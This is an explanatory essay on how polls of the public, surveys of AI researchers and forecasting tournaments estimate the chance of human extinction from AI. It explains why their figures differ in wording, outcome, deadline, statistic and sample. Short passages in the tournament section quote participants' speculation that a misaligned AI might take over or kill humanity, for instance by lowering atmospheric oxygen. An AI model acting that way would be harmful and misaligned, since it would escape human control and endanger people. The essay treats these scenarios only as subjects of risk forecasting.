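# Asking the Public and Experts the Same Question About Human Extinction from AI

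## What would make a question to the public and to experts the same question?

Some people who study artificial intelligence believe that it could cause human extinction, either because people will use it to do enormous harm or because they will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can calculate the probability from past cases because there are none. The available figures are judgments, which researchers and pollsters collect by asking people for a number. Public polling on the question increased in 2023. In May of that year, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

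Estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI differ greatly depending on who gives them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled American adults in June 2023 and estimated that the median adult (the middle one when all answers are ranked) put the chance by 2100 at 15 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5 percent among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 0.38 percent by 2100 in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

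The public's figure is about forty times the superforecasters'. These three numbers can't establish that worry falls as expertise rises, because three teams asked different questions of people in different situations. That conclusion may still be partly right.

| | Public sample | AI researchers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Rethink Priorities | Grace and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
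| Median | 15% | 5% | 0.38% |
| Outcome | Extinction | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Extinction |
| Deadline | 2100 | None | 2100 |
| Setting | Online poll | Survey | Tournament with months of discussion |
| Fieldwork | June 2023 | Autumn 2023 | June to October 2022 |

### What has to agree

The outcome is the most important thing to match, and the words for it are easy to confuse. Extinction means the end of the human species or, in some studies, a fall in population below a stated threshold. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently and severely loses control of its future, without necessarily dying out. A global catastrophe, in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies, is an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. Comparing a poll about extinction with a survey about extinction or disempowerment, as the table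 does, is a typical mismatch.

Comparing answers about different outcomes can even reverse which group appears more worried. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 9 percent chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1 percent chance of extinction, while the median expert gave 20 and 6 percent. Comparing the superforecasters' catastrophe figure with the experts' extinction figure would make the superforecasters seem more worried. Journalists easily make this kind of swap. In September 2026, insider.gr ran a Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article under a headline about whether AI will kill us all, but the survey it then discusses was about the deaths of at least 10 percent of the world's population.

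The two questions should also ask about the same cause of extinction. A question about "AI" covers a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a pathogen, while a question about humans failing to control AI does not, so asking the public the first and researchers the second would be a mismatch. In the 2023 researcher survey, which put the two wordings to different random subsets of respondents, the narrower one got a median of 10 percent and the broader one 5 percent, although the narrower one should logically get the lower number. So one can't simply infer from a question's logic whether its wording will raise or lower the answers.

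The horizon is the deadline in the question, such as "by 2100" or "within the next 100 years", though some questions have none. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans about extinction within 10 and within 50 years. It didn't ask about extinction by 2100 until June, seven weeks later, so even two polls from the same organisation used different horizons. A fixed date also gets closer, so "by 2100" gave respondents 78 years in 2022 but gives them 74 now.

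Some questions carry a condition, such as "if AI progress is rapid", and a conditional probability is a different quantity from a plain one. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 25 percent chance of rapid progress, a 20 percent chance of extinction if it comes, and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability is the weighted sum:

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2% = 5% + 1.5% = 6.5%

The same person can honestly answer 20 percent to the conditional question and 6.5 percent to the plain one without changing her mind. In one real case, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard book talk a question from the 2023 researcher survey, but told them to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The researchers had answered without that instruction.

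The answer format also matters. Respondents might type a percentage, pick from a list of ranges, or fill in odds of "1 in X". Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%", and counted everyone in that range as 2.5 percent when they calculated averages. A superforecaster who believed 0.38 percent would have been counted at more than six times her actual estimate. Asking for odds can change answers much more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave answers nearly a million times apart when researchers put the question in different ways.

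Differences in background information are harder to see because they lie outside the question. A poll respondent may answer in seconds, while participants in the 2022 tournament could argue with one another for four months. Discussion changes answers in some cases but not in others. At Harvard, 89 people answered the same question before and after an hour of talk and discussion, and their median rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Soares was the speaker, and people who come to a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* aren't typical of the public or of experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the tournament, neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views.

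Last, the fieldwork dates would need to match. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent dates from before the release of ChatGPT, and the researchers' 5 percent, from 2023, is also out of date. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest round of the same survey, the researchers' median had doubled to 10 percent by December 2024. The team published that round only in September 2026.

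The question reported to readers is not always the one respondents answered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, sensibly cautions that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Yet the same passage gives AI researchers' "extinction risk within 100 years" as a mean of 14.4 percent, although the researchers had answered a question about extinction or disempowerment, and their median was 5 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake in *Introducing LEAP*, which launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The institute first reported their average, 23 percent, as the probability of that scenario, then corrected this after a reader's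 critique.

### Who does the answering

The people in a public sample are recruited as ordinary people, not for any expertise, but they don't necessarily represent the public. Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through Prolific, an online pool of survey takers, then used a statistical model to adjust for age, sex, race, income, education, party and state so that the result would describe American adults. Other lay samples have no such adjustment. The Harvard audience was mostly lay, but its members had chosen to attend, and about a third of the 89 had already heard or read a great deal about the subject.

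"Experts" covers two quite different groups. One is AI researchers, which here means people whom a survey team contacts because they have published at AI or machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the main series of these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 round and about one in ten people replied. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the addresses come. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI and have, as far as anyone knows, no unusual skill at forecasting.

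Domain experts are specialists who join a forecasting study because they work on a risk such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. For the 2022 forecasting tournament, two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements. A virologist could count as an expert in that study but would never receive an invitation to the AI Impacts survey. So if one article cites "the experts" at 5 percent and another cites them at 3 percent, the two may be citing entirely different people.

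Superforecasters earned the name in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about two years. Karger and colleagues call them "generalists" and the domain experts "specialists". Superforecasters' record is the reason to listen to them, but nobody has yet been able to check whether this skill carries over to questions about 2100.

### Median and mean

Suppose five people give the probabilities 0, 1, 2, 5 and 50 percent. The median is the middle answer, 2 percent. The mean is the sum divided by five, 58 / 5 = 11.6 percent, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried person changes their answer from 50 to 99 percent, the mean rises to 21.4 percent and the median stays at 2 percent.

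Answers about extinction tend to be lopsided, with many low numbers and a tail of very high ones, which is why most of the studies lead with the median. In the June 2023 poll, the mean was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent, and the most common answer was about 1 percent. Among AI researchers that autumn, the mean was 16.2 percent and the median was 5 percent. Comparing the public's median with the researchers' mean would wrongly make the two groups look nearly equal.

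The median has its own weaknesses. It doesn't show that someone answered 50 percent, and that person might be the one worth talking to. It can also jump, because people tend to pick round numbers. The researchers' median rose from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024 while their mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, most likely because a modest shift moved the middle respondent from one popular answer to the next. For very small probabilities, it helps to compare ratios as well as differences. The gap between 0.38 and 5 percent is less than five points, but the second is about thirteen times the first.

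### Three grades of comparison

A comparison is fully matched when researchers ask two or more groups a question with the same wording, outcome, deadline and way of answering at about the same time. Parts of the 2022 tournament, which had a survey of college graduates alongside it, come close to this standard, as does the institute's panel since 2025. When the questions match, a gap between groups reflects differences in the people and what they knew, not in the question. It still matters how much each group had read beforehand, since one person may answer with no preparation and another after months of debate.

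In a partly matched comparison, a new group answers a modified version of a question from an earlier survey. The Harvard study is the clearest example. The audience's median estimate before the talk was around 50 percent, compared with 5 percent for the researchers. Kestin and Soares themselves list the reasons for caution: the audience was self-selected, the question included an added assumption and offered ranges instead of asking for a typed number, and more than two years had passed. The size of such a gap means little, but its direction may still be informative if the changes are too small to have produced it.

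An unmatched comparison sets two separate surveys side by side, such as the public's 15 percent against the researchers' 5. The poll asked about human extinction from AI by 2100, while the researchers' question covered extinction or disempowerment from AI at any time. The researchers' question covers every outcome the poll's does, so a consistent person must give it at least as high a number. The differences in outcome and deadline should therefore have raised the researchers' figure relative to the public's, yet it was lower. If respondents were consistent, matching those two features would widen the gap. That consistency is doubtful, though, because researchers gave the narrower question about control a higher median.

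## What did AI researchers answer, and to which question?

The researchers' 5 percent is the median answer to several different questions in the AI Impacts surveys. Researchers gave it in 2016 to a broader question about how advanced AI would turn out for humanity, in 2022 and 2023 to a question about extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, and in 2023 to a version of that question with a 100-year deadline. Two writers who both cite "5 percent" may therefore be citing different questions from different years.

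### How the 2023 survey worked

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published the year before at five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. For their smaller survey in summer 2022, they wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 people replied, or 17 percent.

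Surveying researchers from four more venues does not seem to have changed the results. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions are identical to those of 2022 and 2016.

To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each researcher a random selection of questions. Nearly everyone got the broad question about humanity's future, and each person then got one of three questions about extinction. About half got one version and a quarter got each of the others. Because the versions were assigned at random, the three groups should have held much the same opinions on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

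### Four questions and seven results

The three extinction questions all asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

- The general question named "future AI advances" as the cause and set no deadline.
- The control question named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", also with no deadline.
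- The 100-year question, new in 2023, repeated the general question and added "within the next 100 years".

For the broad question, researchers instead had to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They divided 100 percent among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The example given for "extremely bad" was human extinction.

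| Question | Year | People answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Broad, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| Broad, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

These findings are now old. The 2022 survey ran from June to August, before the release of ChatGPT, and each of its two extinction medians is based on only about 150 people's answers. The 2023 answers are much firmer statistically, and they came after GPT-4 and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Yet the mean on the general question moved by only half a point, while the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being possible moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

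### Extinction is only part of the answer

All three extinction questions also count disempowerment, meaning that humanity survives but permanently loses control. A researcher who puts 1 percent on extinction and 9 percent on disempowerment should therefore answer 10 percent, and so should one who puts 9 percent on extinction and 1 percent on disempowerment. Their answers would be identical even though they disagree about the risk of extinction alone, which is what most polls of the public cover.

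A consistent respondent's probability of extinction can therefore be no higher than their answer. How much lower it might be is unknown, because the team never asked about extinction alone. AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament did answer a question about extinction alone, by 2100, and their median was 3 percent, but they were different people in a very different setting.

### How much the wording moved researchers

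The narrower control question got the higher median in both years. Could that be luck in who got which version? In 2023 the means differed by 19.4 − 16.2 = 3.2 points. The standard deviations were 26 and 23 points, so the standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is:

√(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 1.2 points

The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance would produce one that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey had far fewer people, and its gap was 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.7. That wouldn't be convincing alone, but it is in the same direction.

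It is less clear why a narrower question would get higher answers. The phrase about human inability to control AI describes a way the disaster could happen, and people often judge an event more likely when they can picture how it would happen. Some respondents may also have taken the inability as given and estimated the chance of disaster if humans couldn't control such systems, which would be higher. The survey can't separate these explanations.

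Adding the 100-year deadline had a weaker effect. The median stayed at 5 percent, and the mean was 14.4 percent instead of 16.2. This difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so it may be partly or wholly due to chance. If it's real, researchers placed nearly nine-tenths of the risk (14.4 / 16.2 = 0.89) within the next century, which fits their forecast of even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. The small difference also suggests that the general question's lack of a deadline is a smaller problem than it might seem for comparisons with polls about 2100.

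Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three versions as "mostly consistent", and compared with the disagreement among researchers that is fair. The middle half of the answers to the general question spanned 19 percentage points, and on the control question they spanned 29. But most people who cite the survey cite one median, and for them the choice of version decides whether the number is 5 or 10. The shares of researchers who answered at least 10 percent vary as well: 47 percent on the general question, 51 percent on the control question and 41 percent on the 100-year question. (In one place Grace and colleagues describe these as the shares who gave "greater than 10%". That can't be right for the control question, since with 51 percent above 10 the median would have to be above 10 too.)

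The broad question shows a bigger wording effect but gets less attention. "Extremely bad" outcomes should include extinction, anything else a respondent considers terrible and, for most people, permanent disempowerment. Respondents also had to assume that the technology arrives, which should raise their estimates. A consistent person should therefore usually give "extremely bad" outcomes at least as high a probability as they give on the general extinction question. But the mean was 9 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2 percent for the general extinction question, even though the answers came from largely the same researchers in the same survey.

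The format is a plausible reason. Five outcomes have to add up to 100, so a respondent who thinks things will probably go well has little left to give to disaster. A question about extinction alone doesn't have this constraint. Grace and colleagues read the similar medians as a hint that respondents who thought of "extremely bad" outcomes mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind. If so, it's hard to see why the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes is so much lower.

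Between 2022 and 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, researchers' answers to the broad question became less pessimistic, while their answers to the general question barely changed. On the broad question, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers giving it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent.

Researchers' dates for future technology are just as sensitive to wording, which suggests that they don't have fixed estimates in mind before they are asked. In 2023 the team asked some respondents when machines would outdo humans at every *task* and others when they would do so in every *occupation*. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events seem nearly the same. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and say they don't know the cause. They also asked half of the respondents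 for the year in which a given probability would be reached, and the other half for the probability by a given year. The date with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when they asked for a year and 34 years away when they asked for a probability.

Other surveys of researchers also got different results with different questions. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues put a broad question with the same five outcomes to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. The 524 who replied gave "extremely bad" a median probability of 2 percent, as Grace and colleagues report. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36 percent agreed. Portfolio describes a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to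 name their main worry about AI in their own words, and 3 percent named existential risk. These results don't contradict a median of 5 or 10 percent. Someone can, for example, put 10 percent on catastrophe and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. But a headline writer could present any of these results as what AI researchers think about doom.

### The round of December 2024

For the December 2024 round, the team wrote to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, removed those from people it had invited by mistake, and analysed 1,580. The median of 10 percent and the mean of 18.3 percent come from the general question. As Portfolio gives it, that question still asked about future AI progress causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and Portfolio mentions no change of wording. It gives no separate medians for the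 control and 100-year questions, but it reports a mean of 18.2 percent for the three versions together, based on 1,489 answers.

The 2023 answers can be pooled in the same way:

(1,321 × 16.2 + 661 × 19.4 + 655 × 14.4) / 2,637 ≈ 16.6%

The pooled mean rose from about 16.6 to 18.2 percent, assuming the team divided respondents among the versions in similar proportions both times. The share of researchers who gave at least 10 percent rose from about 47 to 51 percent, which was probably enough to double the median.

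Researchers still disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles from a December 2024 survey, which is almost certainly this one because the date and median match. A quarter of researchers answered 1 percent or less, and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. Portfolio reports a similar figure, with 26 percent of respondents answering 25 percent or higher. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to defer to. That's a reasonable reaction to the spread, but it overlooks some agreement, since half of these researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more, an estimate very few professions would give for their own work.

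Researchers' policy views hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. Asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent chose a faster pace in 2024 and 34 percent a slower one, compared with 38 and 35 percent in 2023. The main change was in support for "much slower" progress, which rose from 5 to 9 percent. Opinion may have changed considerably since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. That survey question was different from the one about optimism, and a preference for slowing down can't be converted into a probability of extinction, but the result is still a reason to treat the December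 2024 numbers as dated too.

### Did the worried ones reply?

Because 85 percent of the invited researchers didn't respond, those who did may not be typical. A reader posting as "lilly" raised this objection in January 2024 in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post that presented the results in pictures. The commenter argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently if they had.

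In 2023, 47 percent of those who answered the general question gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If 15 percent of the invited researchers replied, then about 7 percent of everyone invited (0.15 × 47) are known to hold this view. The true share would be 7 percent if all the researchers who didn't reply would have answered below 10 percent, and 92 percent if they would all have answered 10 or more. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't narrow the range from the survey's answers alone, without some evidence about who didn't reply.

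Grace and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence against this objection. The invitations described the survey only vaguely, so a researcher with no interest in extinction had little reason to suspect that the topic would come up. This addresses the first step of the objection, though someone who knew the earlier AI Impacts surveys could have guessed. The team also offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, found that the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, and then extended the offer to everyone. Payment helps because it attracts people who don't care much about the subject. More than 90 percent of those who saw any given question answered it, and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it.

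The team then checked who had replied and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is useful, but it can only rule out bias linked to traits the team could observe in people who never replied. Their opinion about extinction isn't one of those traits, and two researchers with the same career and publication record can disagree completely about it. An imbalance between senior and junior researchers would have had little effect on the results, because both groups gave similar answers to the broad question.

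The most persuasive part of the reply is that few respondents were enthusiasts. If the survey had mainly attracted people with strong views about AI's future, many should have reported thinking about it a lot. Only 10.3 percent said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, and 7.6 percent about its timing. People who had thought more about AI risks did give higher numbers, but enthusiasts alone can't have produced the result. Even if all of the 10.3 percent had answered 10 percent or more on the general question, removing them would still leave (47 − 10.3) / 89.7, or about 41 percent, of the remaining researchers giving at least 10 percent.

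The checks don't rule out a milder bias, in which moderately worried researchers were somewhat more likely to reply than their relaxed colleagues. Such a bias could easily account for the difference between a median of 10 percent and one of 5, or between 5 and 3. Grace and colleagues are right that a 15 percent response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size, but an ordinary response rate can still produce a biased sample. They cite an analysis by Hamilton under which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect a rate of around 10 percent. AI Impacts later published answers to common doubts about its methods, and conceded that its terse account of the 2022 survey may have caused some of the misunderstandings.

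The objection is stronger for the 2024 round, in which only about 10 percent of those invited replied. The share of researchers answering 10 percent or more has risen by about four percentage points since 2023, and a small change in who replied would be enough to produce that rise.

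## What happened when the public, experts and superforecasters got the same question in 2022?

The 2022 forecasting tournament, the XPT, allows a better comparison than separate polls and surveys do. Superforecasters and domain experts made their forecasts between June and October. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions and reported their answers as those of the public.

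All three groups estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 2 percent among the graduates who made up the public sample, 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The public's median was about five times the superforecasters', compared with forty times when the questions were not matched.

### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but another of the institute's summaries reverses the two numbers. Williams's count is the right one, because the individual forecasts the institute published include answers from 88 superforecasters on extinction from AI by 2100.

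The organisers advertised for participants that spring on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers probably think about extinction more than most people do. Their post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described teams that would combine superforecasters with specialists on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war.

The institute's domain expert median for each risk includes only the experts on that risk. For AI this was a small group, with 29 people answering the question about 2100. Another 15 participants counted as experts on existential risk in general.

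It's unclear how much the 29 experts knew about machine learning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, quotes Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he dealt with. He met only a small fraction of the participants, so this is weak evidence, but it's still a reason not to assume that these experts resemble the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys.

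Most of the 912 graduates lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. They answered some of the tournament's questions in a survey. Because they had all been to college, they weren't a cross-section of either country.

### What counted as extinction

Participants gave the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. The threshold is very demanding. In a world of eight billion people, a disaster that killed 99.9 percent would leave eight million alive and wouldn't count. Reaching 5,000 takes a loss of about 99.99994 percent:

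1 − 5,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.9999994

Many tournament participants took the threshold seriously in their written arguments. Several teams pointed out that someone would have to find and kill people on remote islands, in jungle villages and in deserts, and one noted that two million people live in the Sahara. On this view, a misaligned AI would have little reason to pursue people who posed no threat to it. Participants with higher forecasts replied that an advanced AI might have technologies nobody has thought of, or might kill everyone as a side effect, for instance by lowering atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from corroding.

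Disempowerment doesn't count at all, unlike in the AI Impacts surveys.

The institute's threshold for a catastrophe is also high, since more than 10 percent of the people alive must die within five years. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20 percent of the world's population, but over decades, so neither would clearly qualify.

For a separate question about when humanity will end, the organisers had to define who counts as human. Williams lists three tests, and passing any one is enough: descent from the humans of 2022 through an unbroken chain of live births, the ability to have viable offspring with them, or recognition as *Homo* by at least half of an imagined panel of 100 biology professors. Under the first test, our descendants would remain human however much they changed, as long as the chain of live births continued. A digital copy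 of a person would probably fail all three.

### From private forecasts to team debate

Participants first made forecasts on their own, and the organisers encouraged them to write down their reasons. Later the organisers put them into teams, where they read and criticised one another's reasoning, revised their numbers and produced a team forecast. Each team also wrote a shared wiki with the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for plausible higher and lower forecasts, and the main points of disagreement.

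There were 59 questions, many with several deadlines, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey complained that this spread the debate too thinly and would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as when advanced AI would become dangerous.

Rewarding accuracy was a harder problem, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Nor would survival reveal much about who was right. If humanity is still here in 2100, the evidence will favour the superforecasters' 0.38 percent over the AI experts' 3 percent by a factor of only:

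(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03

The institute therefore offered money instead for persuasive reasons and for accurate forecasts on questions with early outcomes. On questions about dates after 2030, it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants gave their own forecasts, predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer those predictions were. Astral Codex Ten concludes that these incentives probably didn't distort the extinction figures, since most of the money was for something else. That seems right, although it means that the extinction forecasts depend mainly on participants' honesty and care.

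### The answers on AI

The institute asked for three deadlines, and the groups were much further apart on the near ones.

| Median chance of extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. While the ratio shrank, the gap in percentage points grew from almost nothing to 2.6. Someone could therefore use the same table to argue that the two groups nearly agree or that they disagree wildly.

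The groups also spread the risk differently over time. The graduates' median for 2050 was half of their median for 2100, and the AI experts' was a little over a third. The superforecasters' was 8 percent (0.03 / 0.38), so nearly all of their estimated risk fell after 2050. These ratios are only a rough guide because they compare group medians rather than individuals' answers.

The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent depends on which of them are counted. Among the 78 who filled in a follow-up questionnaire after the tournament, the median tournament forecast was 0.225 percent. The AI experts' median likewise falls from 3 to 2 percent, the same as the graduates', if we count only the 21 who also did the follow-up. The difference between the experts and the graduates is therefore too small to support a claim about which group worries more about AI. Both medians are well above the superforecasters'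 with either subset.

In the same questionnaire, participants made forecasts assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. AGI was defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the economy as profoundly as such systems would. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1 percent and the AI experts' was 6 percent. According to a passage of the tournament report reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, the superforecasters' figure rose from 0.38 to 1 percent.

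That comparison uses two different questions. The conditional question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause or giving a threshold of 5,000 people. Read literally, it covers extinction from any cause, for which the median forecasts without assuming AGI were already 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among experts. Some participants surely understood from the context that the question was about AI, but assuming AGI may have raised forecasts much less than the comparison suggests.

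### Extinction from any cause

The graduates put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5 percent, between the experts' 6 percent and the superforecasters' 1 percent. The expert figure includes all the specialists, whatever their field.

The two sets of numbers are easy to confuse. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director, who co-wrote the tournament report. In it, Karger recalled the median forecasts for extinction from AI as 6 percent among AI experts and 1 percent among superforecasters, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause. Anyone who quoted his figures would overstate the superforecasters' estimate of the AI risk by a factor of more than two.

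Dividing each group's AI median by its any-cause median puts AI's share of the total at 40 percent for the graduates (2 / 5), 38 percent for the superforecasters (0.38 / 1) and 50 percent for the experts (3 / 6). These shares are approximate, because medians don't have to add up and the experts' two figures come from different sets of people. But they are surprisingly close for groups whose estimates of the total differ sixfold. Much of the disagreement about AI may reflect a general disagreement about how fragile humanity is. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found that individual participants who gave higher numbers for AI also tended to give higher numbers for biological risks and nuclear weapons.

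The graduates stand out more on nuclear war. They gave it a 2 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, the same as their figure for AI, while the superforecasters gave it 0.074 percent, about a fifth of their own AI figure. It's hard to see how a nuclear war would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the threshold for extinction. The graduates may have been thinking of a terrible war and paid less attention to that threshold. If so, their AI figure could also include some disasters that fall short of extinction.

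### Catastrophe

The experts and superforecasters were closer together on catastrophe than on extinction. The experts' medians of 20 percent for catastrophe and 6 percent for extinction imply that about 30 percent of catastrophes would end in extinction. The superforecasters' medians of 9 and 1 percent imply about 11 percent. So the experts thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and thought it was nearly three times as likely to lead to extinction if it happened.

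The superforecasters' median forecast for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 2.13 percent. Their extinction figure is 18 percent of that, so they expected more than four in five AI catastrophes to leave at least 5,000 survivors. Astral Codex Ten interprets the forecasts similarly and suggests the forecasters may have been thinking of scenarios where humans win a war against AI, an AI helps terrorists make a bioweapon, or AI takes over and lets people live.

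The graduates also answered questions about catastrophe, but the institute's announcement gives those medians only for the two tournament groups, so the three-way comparison covers only extinction.

### When will humanity end?

The institute asked how likely extinction was by a given date, when it would happen, and how many people would be born from 2023 onwards.

| Median answer | College graduates | Experts | Superforecasters |
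|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| Year of human extinction | 2500 | 6261 | 15,000 |
| People born from 2023 onwards | 9 billion | 135 billion | 500 billion |

The graduates were slightly more hopeful than the experts about this century but expected humanity to end almost 4,000 years sooner. A journalist could therefore cite the same study to report that the public is less worried than the experts or that it is far more worried.

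A simple calculation shows how the answers fit together. If the yearly risk stayed constant from 2022 and extinction had even odds of happening by 2500, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be:

1 − 0.5^(78 / 478) ≈ 11%

The graduates' median was 5 percent, so their answers imply that this century is safer than the ones that follow. The same calculation gives about 1.3 percent for the experts, who answered 6 percent, and about 0.4 percent for the superforecasters, who answered 1 percent. Both tournament groups therefore treated this century as unusually dangerous. According to Williams, the teams argued about this idea, known as the time of perils, which holds that humanity faces a period of high risk and will be much safer if it survives.

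The graduates' figure of nine billion future births is harder to reconcile with their median year of extinction. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, nine billion people will have been born by about 2092, four centuries before that year. Birth rates could fall, but Williams judges the figure too pessimistic even for a world that ends in 2500. Nine billion is also close to the world population demographers expect in the coming decades, so some graduates may have answered with the number of people alive at one time.

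The superforecasters' and experts' figures were also lower than today's birth rate would produce, by a factor of three or four. In their written reasons, most combined a guess about how long humanity would last with a guess about birth rates. The institute didn't collect reasons from the graduates, and Williams acknowledges that the causes of their pessimism are unclear. A commenter on her post suspects that the graduates pictured a few extinction scenarios and answered with a guess at the year these would happen, without weighing how likely it was that none would. Someone who did that could still believe that humanity will probably survive far longer.

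The graduates were also more pessimistic about some things unrelated to extinction. They expected 80 percent of Americans to describe themselves as happy in 2100, while the experts expected 85 percent and the superforecasters 87 percent. But the superforecasters were the most pessimistic about autocracy. They expected 65.5 percent of the world's population to live under it in 2100, compared with 60 percent for the graduates and 55 percent for the experts. So a general tendency to expect the worst explains only some of the graduates' answers.

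### Disagreement within the groups

Among superforecasters who didn't answer exactly zero, the highest estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Half of the group gave less than 0.38 percent. Within that half, some put the risk at one in a thousand and others at far less than one in a million. On a chart with an ordinary percentage scale, these low answers are too close together to tell apart.

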